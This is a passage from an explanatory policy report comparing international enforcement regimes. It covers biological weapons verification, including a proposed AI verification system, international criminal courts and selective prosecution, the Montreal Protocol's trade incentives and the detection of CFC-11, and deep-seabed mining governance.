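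A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. If inspectors visit 5,000 honest laboratories and five that hide weapons work, and they suspect half of the guilty ones and 2 per cent of the honest ones, they will raise on average 2.5 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Only about one alarm in 41 will be correct, and the guilty laboratories that pass can cite the inspection as evidence of compliance.

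Washington's other objections concerned secrecy. Drug and biotechnology companies can lose a great deal if a competitor learns which strain or process they use, and the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied hard against random visits. The government also feared that foreign inspectors at its biodefence laboratories might learn which diseases American soldiers had no protection against.

Supporters of the protocol replied that nobody had promised certainty, that visits would make it harder to hide a programme in a civilian laboratory, and that an alarm would only start an inquiry. In the example, a second check that was equally accurate and fully independent would leave two false alarms and 1.25 correct ones, so more than one in three of the remaining alarms would be correct. Real checks would do worse, because whatever made an honest laboratory look suspicious the first time would probably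 do so again. But the calculation shows that a weak test can still be useful if it leads to a better one.

The supporters had a stronger case on trade secrets. Drug plants already admitted government safety inspectors, and the OPCW had been visiting chemical companies for four years under confidentiality rules. Supporters also complained that American negotiators had pressed for weaker inspections and then rejected the draft partly for being weak. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on secret American biodefence projects that some experts thought came close to breaking the treaty. The report led critics to suspect that the government was protecting these projects as well as its companies.

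### Talks in 2026 and President Trump's AI proposal

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members created a working group on strengthening the treaty. One cause, according to Arms Control Today (2024), was Russia's accusation that year that the United States and Ukraine were conducting biological weapons activity, which both denied. The group decides by consensus, so every member effectively has a veto. In December 2025, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

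The group has agreed in principle that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification. In February 2026 the United States wanted the new group to discuss only the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many other countries wanted it to cover more of the treaty. Some of them wanted to include the treaty's promise of peaceful scientific cooperation, which matters to developing countries that resent export restrictions. In August the United States also questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

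By the end of that session delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because the agreement is provisional until they accept the whole document, and the unresolved parts include the oldest disputes, such as transfer controls. The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Even if delegates do agree, the result would be more talks about verification, and inspectors would still be years away at best.

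President Trump therefore surprised specialists when he told the General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the biological treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan, and the subject took up less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech.

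The fullest explanation came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, advertised in UNODA's flyer *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again at the end, without connecting it to AI. CBW Events' day-by-day account of the August 2026 talks records no American proposal for an AI verification system.

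AI could examine more scientific papers, trade records and satellite images than any team of analysts. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, its value for verification lies in processing data at that scale. But unless inspectors had a right of entry, the system would have only the data that governments publish or fail to hide, and that data would leave out most of a secret programme like the Soviet Union's.

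More data does not necessarily reveal a purpose either. *Trump-Xi Summit*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, points out that the use of a biological tool is almost no guide to the user's intent. It cites a recent example from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic tried to judge whether users meant harm by looking at both the science they asked about and who they appeared to be, but its safeguards still let through some work that could have contributed to a weapon.

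Fluegel thinks the technical objections are right but miss an opportunity. An American president had spoken in favour of verification after more than two decades of reluctance, and diplomats could have used his speech to get money and attention for the treaty. In December 2025, Fluegel warned that the chance was already slipping away. The American position on legally binding measures in August 2026 suggests the speech did not change policy much.

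### Why only one treaty got inspectors

Technology explains part of the difference. Chemical arsenals weighed thousands of tonnes, and inspectors could watch them being destroyed. Inspectors are less likely to detect biological weapons work, so each inspection deters less. But Britain, Germany and other American allies with large drug industries faced the same technology in 2001 and were still willing to accept the protocol. Governments also inspect the chemical industry, even though it too has many dual-use plants.

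Companies mattered more than in the nuclear case. American chemical manufacturers helped design the chemical treaty's inspections and lobbied the Senate to approve it. Governments had deliberately given them a commercial motive by restricting trade in listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The manufacturers' association estimated that staying out would cost up to $600 million a year in lost sales. Drug companies opposed random visits under the biological protocol, which offered them no comparable reward.

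Great-power interests were probably the main reason the chemical weapons treaty got inspectors and the biological weapons treaty did not. In the 1980s the United States had an ageing chemical arsenal that Congress had ordered it to destroy, and it wanted to be sure that the larger Soviet arsenal would be destroyed too. Accepting inspections at home was a good exchange for inspections in the Soviet Union. But the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, so by 2001 it had none left to trade away. Inspections would have opened its laboratories in return for a doubtful chance of catching another country breaking the treaty.

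The other negotiators could have adopted the protocol without the United States, as more than 120 countries had done with a ban on landmines in 1997, but they dropped it. Without the United States, the inspections would have missed the world's largest biotechnology industry, and companies in other countries would have faced requirements that their American competitors did not.

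## International criminal courts: whose leaders are tried

International criminal courts try individuals, mainly for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity (widespread or systematic attacks on civilians). They can send a president or a general to prison, whereas sanctions on a whole country rarely punish the person who gave the orders. Since 1945, critics have complained that these courts try the leaders of weak or defeated countries but not those of strong ones.

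### Nuremberg and Tokyo

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union set up the Nuremberg tribunal in August 1945. Its charter covered only the major war criminals of the European Axis, and each of the four governments supplied a judge and a team of prosecutors. The judges convicted 19 defendants and acquitted three.

The Allies had themselves done some of the things they prosecuted at Nuremberg. The Soviet Union had divided Poland with Germany in 1939, and Soviet prosecutors charged the Germans with murdering thousands of Polish officers at Katyn, though the Soviet secret police had shot them. The judges left Katyn out of their verdict. Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, privately told President Truman that the French were mistreating prisoners of war and that other Allies were plundering. Allied conduct did help one defendant, Admiral Karl Dönitz. Admiral Chester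 Nimitz testified in writing that American submarines had also sunk ships without warning, and the judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the rules of submarine warfare.

In Tokyo, judges from eleven countries convicted 25 Japanese leaders. Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge, would have acquitted them all, partly because he thought the victors were applying laws made after the acts they punished. The United States exempted Emperor Hirohito from trial because it wanted his help in governing Japan. It also exempted the scientists of Unit 731, who had killed prisoners in biological weapons experiments, in return for their research results.

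### Why the Yugoslavia tribunal did not investigate NATO

The UN Security Council created a tribunal in 1993 to try crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia. Its statute made no exception for foreigners, so it applied to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia between March and June 1999, which the Council had not authorised. The bombing killed about 500 civilians. The tribunal's prosecutor, Louise Arbour, had a committee review the campaign. On 2 June 2000 her successor, Carla Del Ponte, told the Council that she would not open an investigation.

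The committee found no sign that NATO had deliberately attacked civilians. For the disputed strikes, it concluded that either the law was too unclear or investigators were unlikely to find enough evidence against senior officials. One of these strikes hit the Serbian state television building in Belgrade and killed 16 people. The committee thought that the building was a lawful target if it formed part of the military communications network, and that the deaths did not seem clearly out of proportion to the military gain.

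Amnesty International called the same strike a war crime. The committee had assumed that NATO's press statements were generally reliable, and NATO had answered its questions only in general terms. Critics added that prosecutors normally find evidence by investigating, so expecting not to find it was a poor reason not to open an investigation. NATO countries also paid for much of the tribunal, as the alliance's spokesman pointed out during the bombing, and their troops arrested its suspects in Bosnia. Del Ponte later wrote in her memoirs that NATO would not have cooperated and that she had reached the limit of what politics allowed the tribunal to do.

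Serbian forces had killed far more civilians in Kosovo than NATO had, so a prosecutor with limited money had good reason to deal with them first. But this does not explain why an inquiry into NATO never began.

### How the International Criminal Court gets a case

In 1998, 120 states voted for the Rome Statute, the treaty that created a permanent International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The court opened in 2002 and has 125 members, but the United States, China and Russia are not members. It can take a case in three ways. *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026) describes the first two.

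1. Territory: somebody of any nationality commits the crime in a member state.
2. Nationality: a citizen of a member state commits it anywhere in the world.
3. Referral: the Security Council sends the court a situation, even one in a country that never joined.

A country that has not joined the court can also accept its authority over crimes on its own soil, as Ukraine did before it joined in 2025. The court may act only when national courts are unwilling or unable to prosecute. It grants no exemption for high office under Article 27 of its statute, titled "Irrelevance of official capacity" (International Criminal Court, 2021). But the court has no police and depends on states to make arrests.

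The Council can also pause a case for twelve months at a time. An early draft of the statute required the Council's permission before the court could take up a matter the Council was already handling, so a single veto could have blocked a case. Under the final text, a case goes ahead unless the Council votes to defer it, and any permanent member can veto the deferral. The snapback clause on Iran later reversed the default in a similar way.

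The United States soon made use of this power. In June 2002 it vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia, and the next month the Council gave peacekeepers from states that had not joined the court a year's immunity. The Council renewed the immunity once, but Washington dropped a third request in 2004 after losing support over photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

Great powers obtained a firmer exemption for the crime of aggression, which means planning or starting an illegal war. The court cannot try a citizen of a non-member state for aggression unless the Council refers the case. Russian leaders can therefore face charges over how they fight in Ukraine, but not over the decision to invade.

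### Darfur, Libya and Syria

The Council has referred two situations to the court, both in African countries that had not joined. It referred Darfur, in western Sudan, in March 2005 by 11 votes to none, with the United States and China among the four abstaining. It referred Libya unanimously in February 2011. The United States, China and Russia all voted for the Libya referral, though none of them had joined the court.

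Under both resolutions, if a state that was not a member of the court sent personnel on an operation authorised by the Council, only that state could try them for what they did there. The Darfur resolution also covered African Union operations. When NATO bombed Libya with the Council's approval a few weeks after the Libya resolution, this rule protected American pilots but not British and French pilots, whose countries were members.

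The Council then did little to help the court make arrests. In 2009 the court issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, but he kept visiting the court's member states, including South Africa in 2015. Sudan did not hand him over even after the army overthrew him in 2019. The first conviction from a Council referral came in October 2025, when judges found a Darfur militia leader guilty more than twenty years after the referral.

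In May 2014 France proposed referring Syria to the court, as government forces and several armed groups were committing atrocities there. More than 60 countries sponsored the draft, and 13 Council members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it. The draft had the same exemption for outsiders, which helped win American support. Syria was not a member of the court, so the veto left the court with no general authority over crimes there.

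### Counting the suspects

The counts below cover everyone named in a public warrant or summons, including several people accused of interfering with witnesses. They are approximate because the court keeps some warrants secret for years.

| Nationality or affiliation | 2005 to May 2022 | June 2022 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| African | 46 | 12 |
| Russian, or officials of Russian-backed South Ossetia | 0 | 9 |
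| Israeli | 0 | 2 |
| Palestinian | 0 | 1 |
| Afghan | 0 | 2 |
| Filipino | 0 | 1 |
| American, British, Chinese or French | 0 | 0 |

For its first seventeen years of warrants, the court publicly accused only Africans. Its defenders reply that African governments had asked for most of these investigations. Quell makes the same point in *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026). Uganda, the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali all referred themselves to the court. This answers the charge that outsiders singled out Africa, but a government that invites the court in usually expects it to pursue the government's enemies. In Uganda, the court charged five rebel commanders and no one from the army.

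The pattern changed on 17 March 2023, when judges at the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of children from occupied Ukraine. In November 2024 the court issued one for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, over alleged crimes in Gaza. The court treats Gaza as part of the territory of Palestine, which joined the court in 2015, but Israel disputes this. Both leaders deny the charges.

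Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, was the first of these leaders to be jailed. Police arrested him in Manila in March 2025 over killings in his campaign against drugs. He had taken his country out of the court in 2019, but the court keeps its authority over crimes committed before a withdrawal. His arrest probably depended more on the fact that he had lost power and his successor, once an ally, had become a rival. Quell reported in September 2026 that his trial was due to open in November.

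The newer warrants weaken the claim that the court pursues only Africans. They do less to rebut the claim that it spares powerful states, because the only suspects from a great power are Russian and none is in custody.

### How powerful states responded

American opposition to the International Criminal Court began before the court had any suspects. A US law enacted in August 2002 bars most cooperation with the court and lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans it detains, so critics call the law the Hague Invasion Act. The United States also persuaded about a hundred governments to promise not to hand over Americans to the court, and cut military aid to some that refused.

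In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the court's warrants for Israeli leaders and its inquiry into American conduct in Afghanistan. By September 2026 his administration had sanctioned more than a dozen judges, prosecutors and staff. The sanctions freeze their property in the United States and forbid American companies to serve them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge who had approved the Netanyahu warrant, told *Le Monde* in 2025 that companies had closed his accounts and that a travel site had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Some European banks also turn sanctioned customers away because the banks need access to the dollar. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three judges are suing the American government.

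On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court (ICC) and gave Americans six months to end their business with it. "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC," said Secretary of State Marco Rubio (Lee, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). The court's members usually hold their yearly assembly in New York when they elect judges, but in 2026 they moved it to The Hague and cut it from eleven days to eight, partly because the court's president was under sanctions (Jimenez Martinez, *Governing Under Siege*, 2026).

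Russia put the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and several of its judges on a wanted list in 2023. In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Khan and eight judges to prison in their absence. These sentences do less harm than American sanctions because few judges need to use Russian banks.

In November 2026, a declaration by Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called respect for officials' immunity "paramount", according to Meduza's *Putin, Trump, and Xi warn International Criminal Court against ‘abusing its jurisdiction’* (2026). Their countries, the three strongest non-members of the court, agree on little else about world order, but each would gain if the court could not charge sitting heads of state.

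Burundi left the International Criminal Court in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, each after the court began examining its government's conduct. Reuters' *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) reported that seven more members had started the one-year withdrawal process by late November 2026: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela, Chad, Nauru and Tajikistan. American pressure worked on Chad, which announced its exit four days after a telephone call from a US official. The military rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had decided earlier, denouncing the court as a tool of imperialism, though Quell quotes a legal scholar who thinks they want to escape accountability for harming their own people. Hungary also announced that it would leave, but stayed after a change of government.

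The remaining members have not given way so far. On 7 December 2026 they unanimously created a contact group to seek the lifting of the sanctions. The group cannot make decisions for them, and the meeting did not adopt the American demands to limit the court's powers, according to Reuters' *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026). But van den Berg found that several diplomats privately thought the members could "clarify" the rule on leaders of non-member states. Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court’s jurisdiction* (2026) warned that such a concession would severely weaken the court.

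### Unjust, or merely incomplete?

One defence of selective courts is that guilt is personal. If the police catch one murderer and miss another, the first has no right to go free. Ernest van den Haag made this argument about the American death penalty in *The Ultimate Punishment* (1986), where he held that unequal justice is still justice for those who deserve it. The Nuremberg defendants had committed their crimes regardless of what the Soviet Union did at Katyn, and a court that waited until it could try everyone would never have tried them.

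The philosopher Stephen Nathanson objected, in *Does It Matter If the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?* (1985), that it matters why some guilty people are selected for punishment and others are not. If the police always release murderers from rich families, the poor murderers in prison are still guilty, but the police are treating them worse for a reason unrelated to their crimes. This also harms people other than the defendants, because victims of the rich get no justice and rich families learn that they can kill without punishment.

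Both arguments can be right. The trial of a guilty man can be fair even if a more powerful man escapes, but the institution that chose between them may still be acting unjustly. Much depends on whether the court could have chosen otherwise. It has no general authority over Syria because Russia and China vetoed a referral, and it would be odd to blame the judges for that. The exemptions in the Darfur and Libya referrals are worse, because the states that wrote them decided in advance whose crimes the court could try.

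Afghanistan is the hardest case for the court's defenders because the court itself chose not to pursue Americans there. Afghanistan is a member, so the court had jurisdiction over American soldiers and intelligence officers who tortured prisoners in the country. In 2020 appeal judges approved an investigation that covered them, the Taliban and Afghan government forces. The next year Khan, the new prosecutor, set aside the American part to concentrate on the Taliban and the local branch of Islamic State, saying that his resources were limited.

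Judges formally closed the American part of the Afghanistan investigation in November 2026, a month after the sanctions on the whole court. They said prosecutors had not shown they could investigate it effectively, according to Reuters' *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026), and the prosecutors have appealed. The inquiry had been dormant for five years, so the judges may have had reasons other than the sanctions. But difficulty in investigating was also the reason for not pursuing NATO in 2000, and powerful states can create that difficulty by refusing to cooperate.

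### Can territorial jurisdiction reach a great power?

Rubio's legal complaint is that the court pursues officials whose governments have not consented to its authority, as Massoud reports in *US sanctions imposed on ICC president and senior lawyer* (2026). The usual answer is that the court doesn't need their consent. If an American commits murder in Paris, France may try him without US consent. Dapo Akande, a professor of international law, argued in 2003 that states may hand this power to a court they share. Madeline Morris had objected that official acts are different, because a court that judges a soldier for carrying out his government's policy is in effect judging the government, which never agreed to that.

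Akande's argument seems stronger for ordinary soldiers, since states have long tried captured foreigners for war crimes. It is weaker for a sitting president, whom other countries' courts generally may not try. The court's appeal judges ruled in 2019 that this immunity does not apply before an international court. Several member states are unconvinced, and France said in 2024 that Netanyahu had immunity because Israel is not a member.

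In practice, whether the court can try a leader depends on where he travels and how long he stays in power. Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa in 2023, but visited Mongolia in 2024 and Tajikistan in 2025. Both countries were members of the court, but neither arrested him. The court could only criticise them, and Tajikistan is now leaving. A leader who chooses his destinations carefully has almost no chance of arrest, so the expected penalty is small even if the sentence would be life in prison.

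A leader is more likely to be handed over for trial after he loses office. Serbia sent Slobodan Milošević to the Yugoslavia tribunal in 2001, after he had fallen from power and while the country needed American aid. Rodrigo Duterte's arrest also followed a political change in the Philippines. Such a change could happen in Russia, but outside governments would have much less power to force a handover than they had over Serbia. The United States has worked hard to keep its own officials from being tried this way, which suggests that it takes the risk seriously, even though none of them has ever faced a warrant.

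### What a tribunal for dangerous technology would inherit

A tribunal that tried people for making or releasing a dangerous technology would first need a definition of the crime. Great powers have already shaped which weapons the Rome Statute lists. In 1998 India wanted it to name nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers refused. Some developing countries then opposed naming only chemical and biological weapons, which they saw as a ban on poor countries' weapons. The final text covered poison gas in older wording but did not mention biological or nuclear weapons. Members added biological weapons in 2017, but the amendment applies only to states that accept it.

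Accidents would be harder to prosecute than weapons offences. Prosecutors at the court generally have to prove that the accused acted with intent and knowledge, and a researcher whose pathogen escapes may have had neither. A tribunal could avoid this problem by making it a crime to run a forbidden experiment, whatever the result. A breach would then be easy to recognise, as in the American plan of 1946, if inspectors could enter the laboratory.

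The court's territorial jurisdiction might extend to crimes that begin in a non-member state and end in a member state. Myanmar is not a member, but its army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, which is a member. Judges decided in 2018 that the court could hear the case because part of the crime, the crossing of the border, took place in Bangladesh. On the same reasoning, a court could claim authority over someone who deliberately released an engineered virus in a non-member state if the virus killed people in a member state.

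A technology tribunal would still need evidence and custody of the accused, and the state hosting the laboratory would probably control both. That state might prefer to keep the scientists at work, as the United States did with Unit 731. The tribunal would also need computers, banks and technical experts, and an American order put the ICC's access to such services in doubt. It would depend on outside help even more than the ICC does, because many of the people able to interpret its evidence would work for the companies and governments it was investigating.

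## Ozone and the deep seabed: two global bodies with real authority over an industry

Two treaties of the 1980s gave international bodies authority over commercial industries. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments ended nearly all production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982, the International Seabed Authority licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The United States helped lead the ozone treaty but never joined the seabed treaty. Since April 2025, it has been speeding up its own licensing of mining in the same area.

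### How the Montreal Protocol works

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, drift into the upper atmosphere intact. Sunlight there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed a treaty in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

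The members soon went much further, thanks to an unusual rule for changing the limits. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can tighten the schedule "as a last resort", according to the treaty text reproduced by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Since a 1990 amendment took effect, the majority must also include most of the developing countries voting and most of the industrial ones. The new limits bind every member, including those that voted against them, and no parliament has to ratify them. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) contains the first such changes, which members agreed in London on 29 June 1990 and which took effect on 7 March 1991.

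In practice members have settled these changes by consensus, but a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it. A vote can tighten limits only on chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new family of chemicals takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Any member may also leave on a year's notice. States therefore still consent to later decisions, but they do so once, in advance.

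Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) restricts trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later stopped exporting CFCs to them. Members also banned imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member that could show it was keeping to the treaty's limits was exempt from these bans. Taiwan, which cannot join UN treaties, cut its use of CFCs anyway. The treaty also raised the possibility of banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Members dropped the idea because customs officers could not have identified the goods.

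Poorer countries needed a different incentive. China and India used few CFCs in 1987 but expected to make millions of refrigerators, and both stayed out of the treaty at first. It already gave developing countries ten more years to comply. In 1990 the members added a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its committee has seven members from industrial countries and seven from developing countries. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in funding, and every UN member state now belongs to the treaty.

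The treaty has no inspectors. Governments report their own production and trade, and a ten-member committee reviews those that fall short. The most important early case was Russia, which announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports over its objections, and foreign donors paid most of the cost of bringing it back into compliance by closing its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

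### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties

The economist Scott Barrett explains the treaty's success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) using 1988 estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The estimates cover the years up to 2165 and are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States cuts CFCs alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |
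| All members of the treaty cut CFCs | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

On these figures, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. The treaty added another $2.2 trillion in benefits at no extra cost. Most of the benefits came from avoiding skin cancer deaths, many of them far in the future, so the totals depend heavily on how one values such deaths today. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of fifty, the cuts would still have been worth making.

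Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), compares this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which the United States never ratified. One estimate he uses put the American cost of Kyoto at about $325 billion and the American benefit at about $12 billion. Sunstein points out that ozone depletion and climate change are alike in many ways, since the gases that cause them stay in the atmosphere for a very long time and no country can solve either problem alone. How much the United States stood to gain from each agreement is therefore a good explanation of why it treated them so differently.

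Most countries had less to gain than the United States, and Barrett's theory deals with their temptation to let others do the work. He calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining, given what the rest are doing. Because there is no world government to enforce the treaty, the treaty itself has to create those incentives.

A simple version of his model shows how hard this is. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 10 units and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. A country acting alone would lose 7, so none does. If four countries cut together, each gains 4 × 3 − 10 = 2. If one of them leaves, the other three would each get 9 for a cost of 10, so they stop too, and the country that left loses its gain of 2. A group of four is therefore stable. In a group of five, a country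 that leaves saves 10 and gives up only 3, because the other four keep cutting. Membership stops at four, although each country would gain 290 if all 100 took part. In general, the stable number of members is the cost of one country's cut divided by the benefit that cut gives each country, rounded up.

A trade ban changes the result. Suppose an outsider loses 0.1 units for every member it can no longer trade with freely. With *m* members already in the treaty, joining pays when

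3 + 0.1 × *m* > 10

or when *m* is above 70. Below that number outsiders stay out, and above it they have reason to join. A treaty of this kind needs a large membership almost from the start. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986.

The threat also has to be believable, because a member that stops trading with an outsider usually hurts itself as well. Members of the ozone agreement had a reason to carry it out, because if they had kept buying from outsiders, CFC production would have moved to those countries and undone the members' own cuts. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, doubts that this would transfer easily to greenhouse gases, where strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends breaking the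 problem into linked agreements on separate gases.

The structure of the industry helped too. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont opposed regulation for years, but in 1986 it accepted limits and said it could have substitutes within about five years if the market justified them. A worldwide limit suited it better than an American one, which would have left foreign competitors free to sell the cheaper old chemicals. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the treaty was a case of "science serving public policy". The science certainly came first, but the strongest state and its largest producer could also afford the policy.

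### Catching banned CFC-11, 2018 to 2021

CFC-11 was once widely used to make insulating foam, but countries had reported almost no new production since 2010. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), by Stephen Montzka and colleagues, compared those reports with measurements of the air. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 at a roughly known rate, so its concentration should fall predictably once emissions stop. At remote measuring stations, the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. The researchers calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about 25 per cent. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the rise, so the researchers concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

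Matthew Rigby and colleagues looked for the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They took readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and used weather models to trace polluted air to its origin. Yearly emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes (± 3,000) higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, most of which came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Too few stations cover the rest of the world to show where the remainder came from.

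In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam companies were using CFC-11 because it was cheap. China disputed the scale of the problem but inspected factories and closed some illegal producers. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 per cent, between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. A companion study by Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level.

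In this case outsiders detected a breach inside a great power without its permission, because the wind carried the chemical to Korea and Japan. Nuclear inspectors cannot do this at an undeclared plant. The treaty's members imposed no penalty on China, so exposure and the Chinese government's own enforcement seem to have been enough to end the breach. But the suspects were mostly small companies breaking Chinese law, and the government lost little by closing them. Exposure would probably have achieved less if the chemical had mattered to the army or a leading industry.

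### The International Seabed Authority and the 1994 rewrite

The deep ocean floor holds potato-sized rocks, called nodules, that contain nickel, cobalt, manganese and copper. The richest known field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. The Law of the Sea Convention makes the seabed beyond national waters "the common heritage of humankind", so no state may claim any of it, and the benefits of mining must be shared. Only the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, may license that mining for the convention's members. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the convention now has as members 172 states, along with the European Union, the Cook Islands, Niue and Palestine.

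On paper, the Authority has more of the powers of a government than most international bodies. It writes the rules, awards contracts, and can suspend or cancel those contracts. Members must accept the rulings of a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The convention also provides for the Authority to own a mining company, the Enterprise, much as the first American planners of 1946 wanted an international body to own uranium. A company from an industrial country that applies for a site must normally offer an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority reserves half for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

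President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982. He objected that it limited production, forced companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise, and did not guarantee the United States a seat on the Authority's governing Council. It also let other states amend the mining rules later without American consent. The other industrial countries shared many of these complaints, and most stayed out too.

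An agreement adopted in July 1994 met nearly all of these objections. It removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. The Enterprise would have to start with joint ventures and get no guaranteed money from governments. The agreement also guaranteed the United States, as the largest economy at the time, a seat on the 36-member Council if it joined. The Council can decide most matters by a two-thirds vote, but a majority in any one of its groups can block a decision. The groups for the largest consumers of the minerals and the largest investors have four seats each, so three states in either group can block a decision.

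President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent it, along with the convention, to the Senate, where approval requires 67 of 100 votes. A Senate committee backed the convention in 2004 and 2007, but it never reached a full vote. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to defeat it. Opponents disliked paying royalties to an international body and submitting to its decisions. The other members had made their concessions before the United States was committed, and could not take them back. The concessions did help bring in Germany, Japan and Britain, which all joined within a few years.

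The Council must adopt rules for commercial mining by consensus, and members have been working on them since 2014. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which was sponsoring a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, tried to speed up the work. It invoked a clause that gave the Authority until the summer of 2023 to finish, as a longer Congressional Research Service report from April 2026 explains. The Council missed that deadline. It made some progress in July 2026 but did not finish, and talks will resume in March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). How to share the money is among the matters still unsettled.

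### The American route since April 2025

A 1980 US law allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. Congress meant it as a temporary measure until there was a treaty. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984, two of which Lockheed Martin still holds, and then none for more than forty years. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to speed up licensing, citing the need for critical minerals, the metals that industry and defence depend on. In January 2026 NOAA began to let companies apply for exploration and mining together.

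By 18 November 2026, NOAA had accepted seven applications from five companies as complete, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026). Six were for exploration and one, from The Metals Company's American subsidiary, was for both exploration and mining. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reported that the areas companies hold or seek under American law in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone equal about half the area the Authority has designated for mining there. Some of the claims overlap, and about 80,000 square kilometres lie in areas the Authority has reserved.

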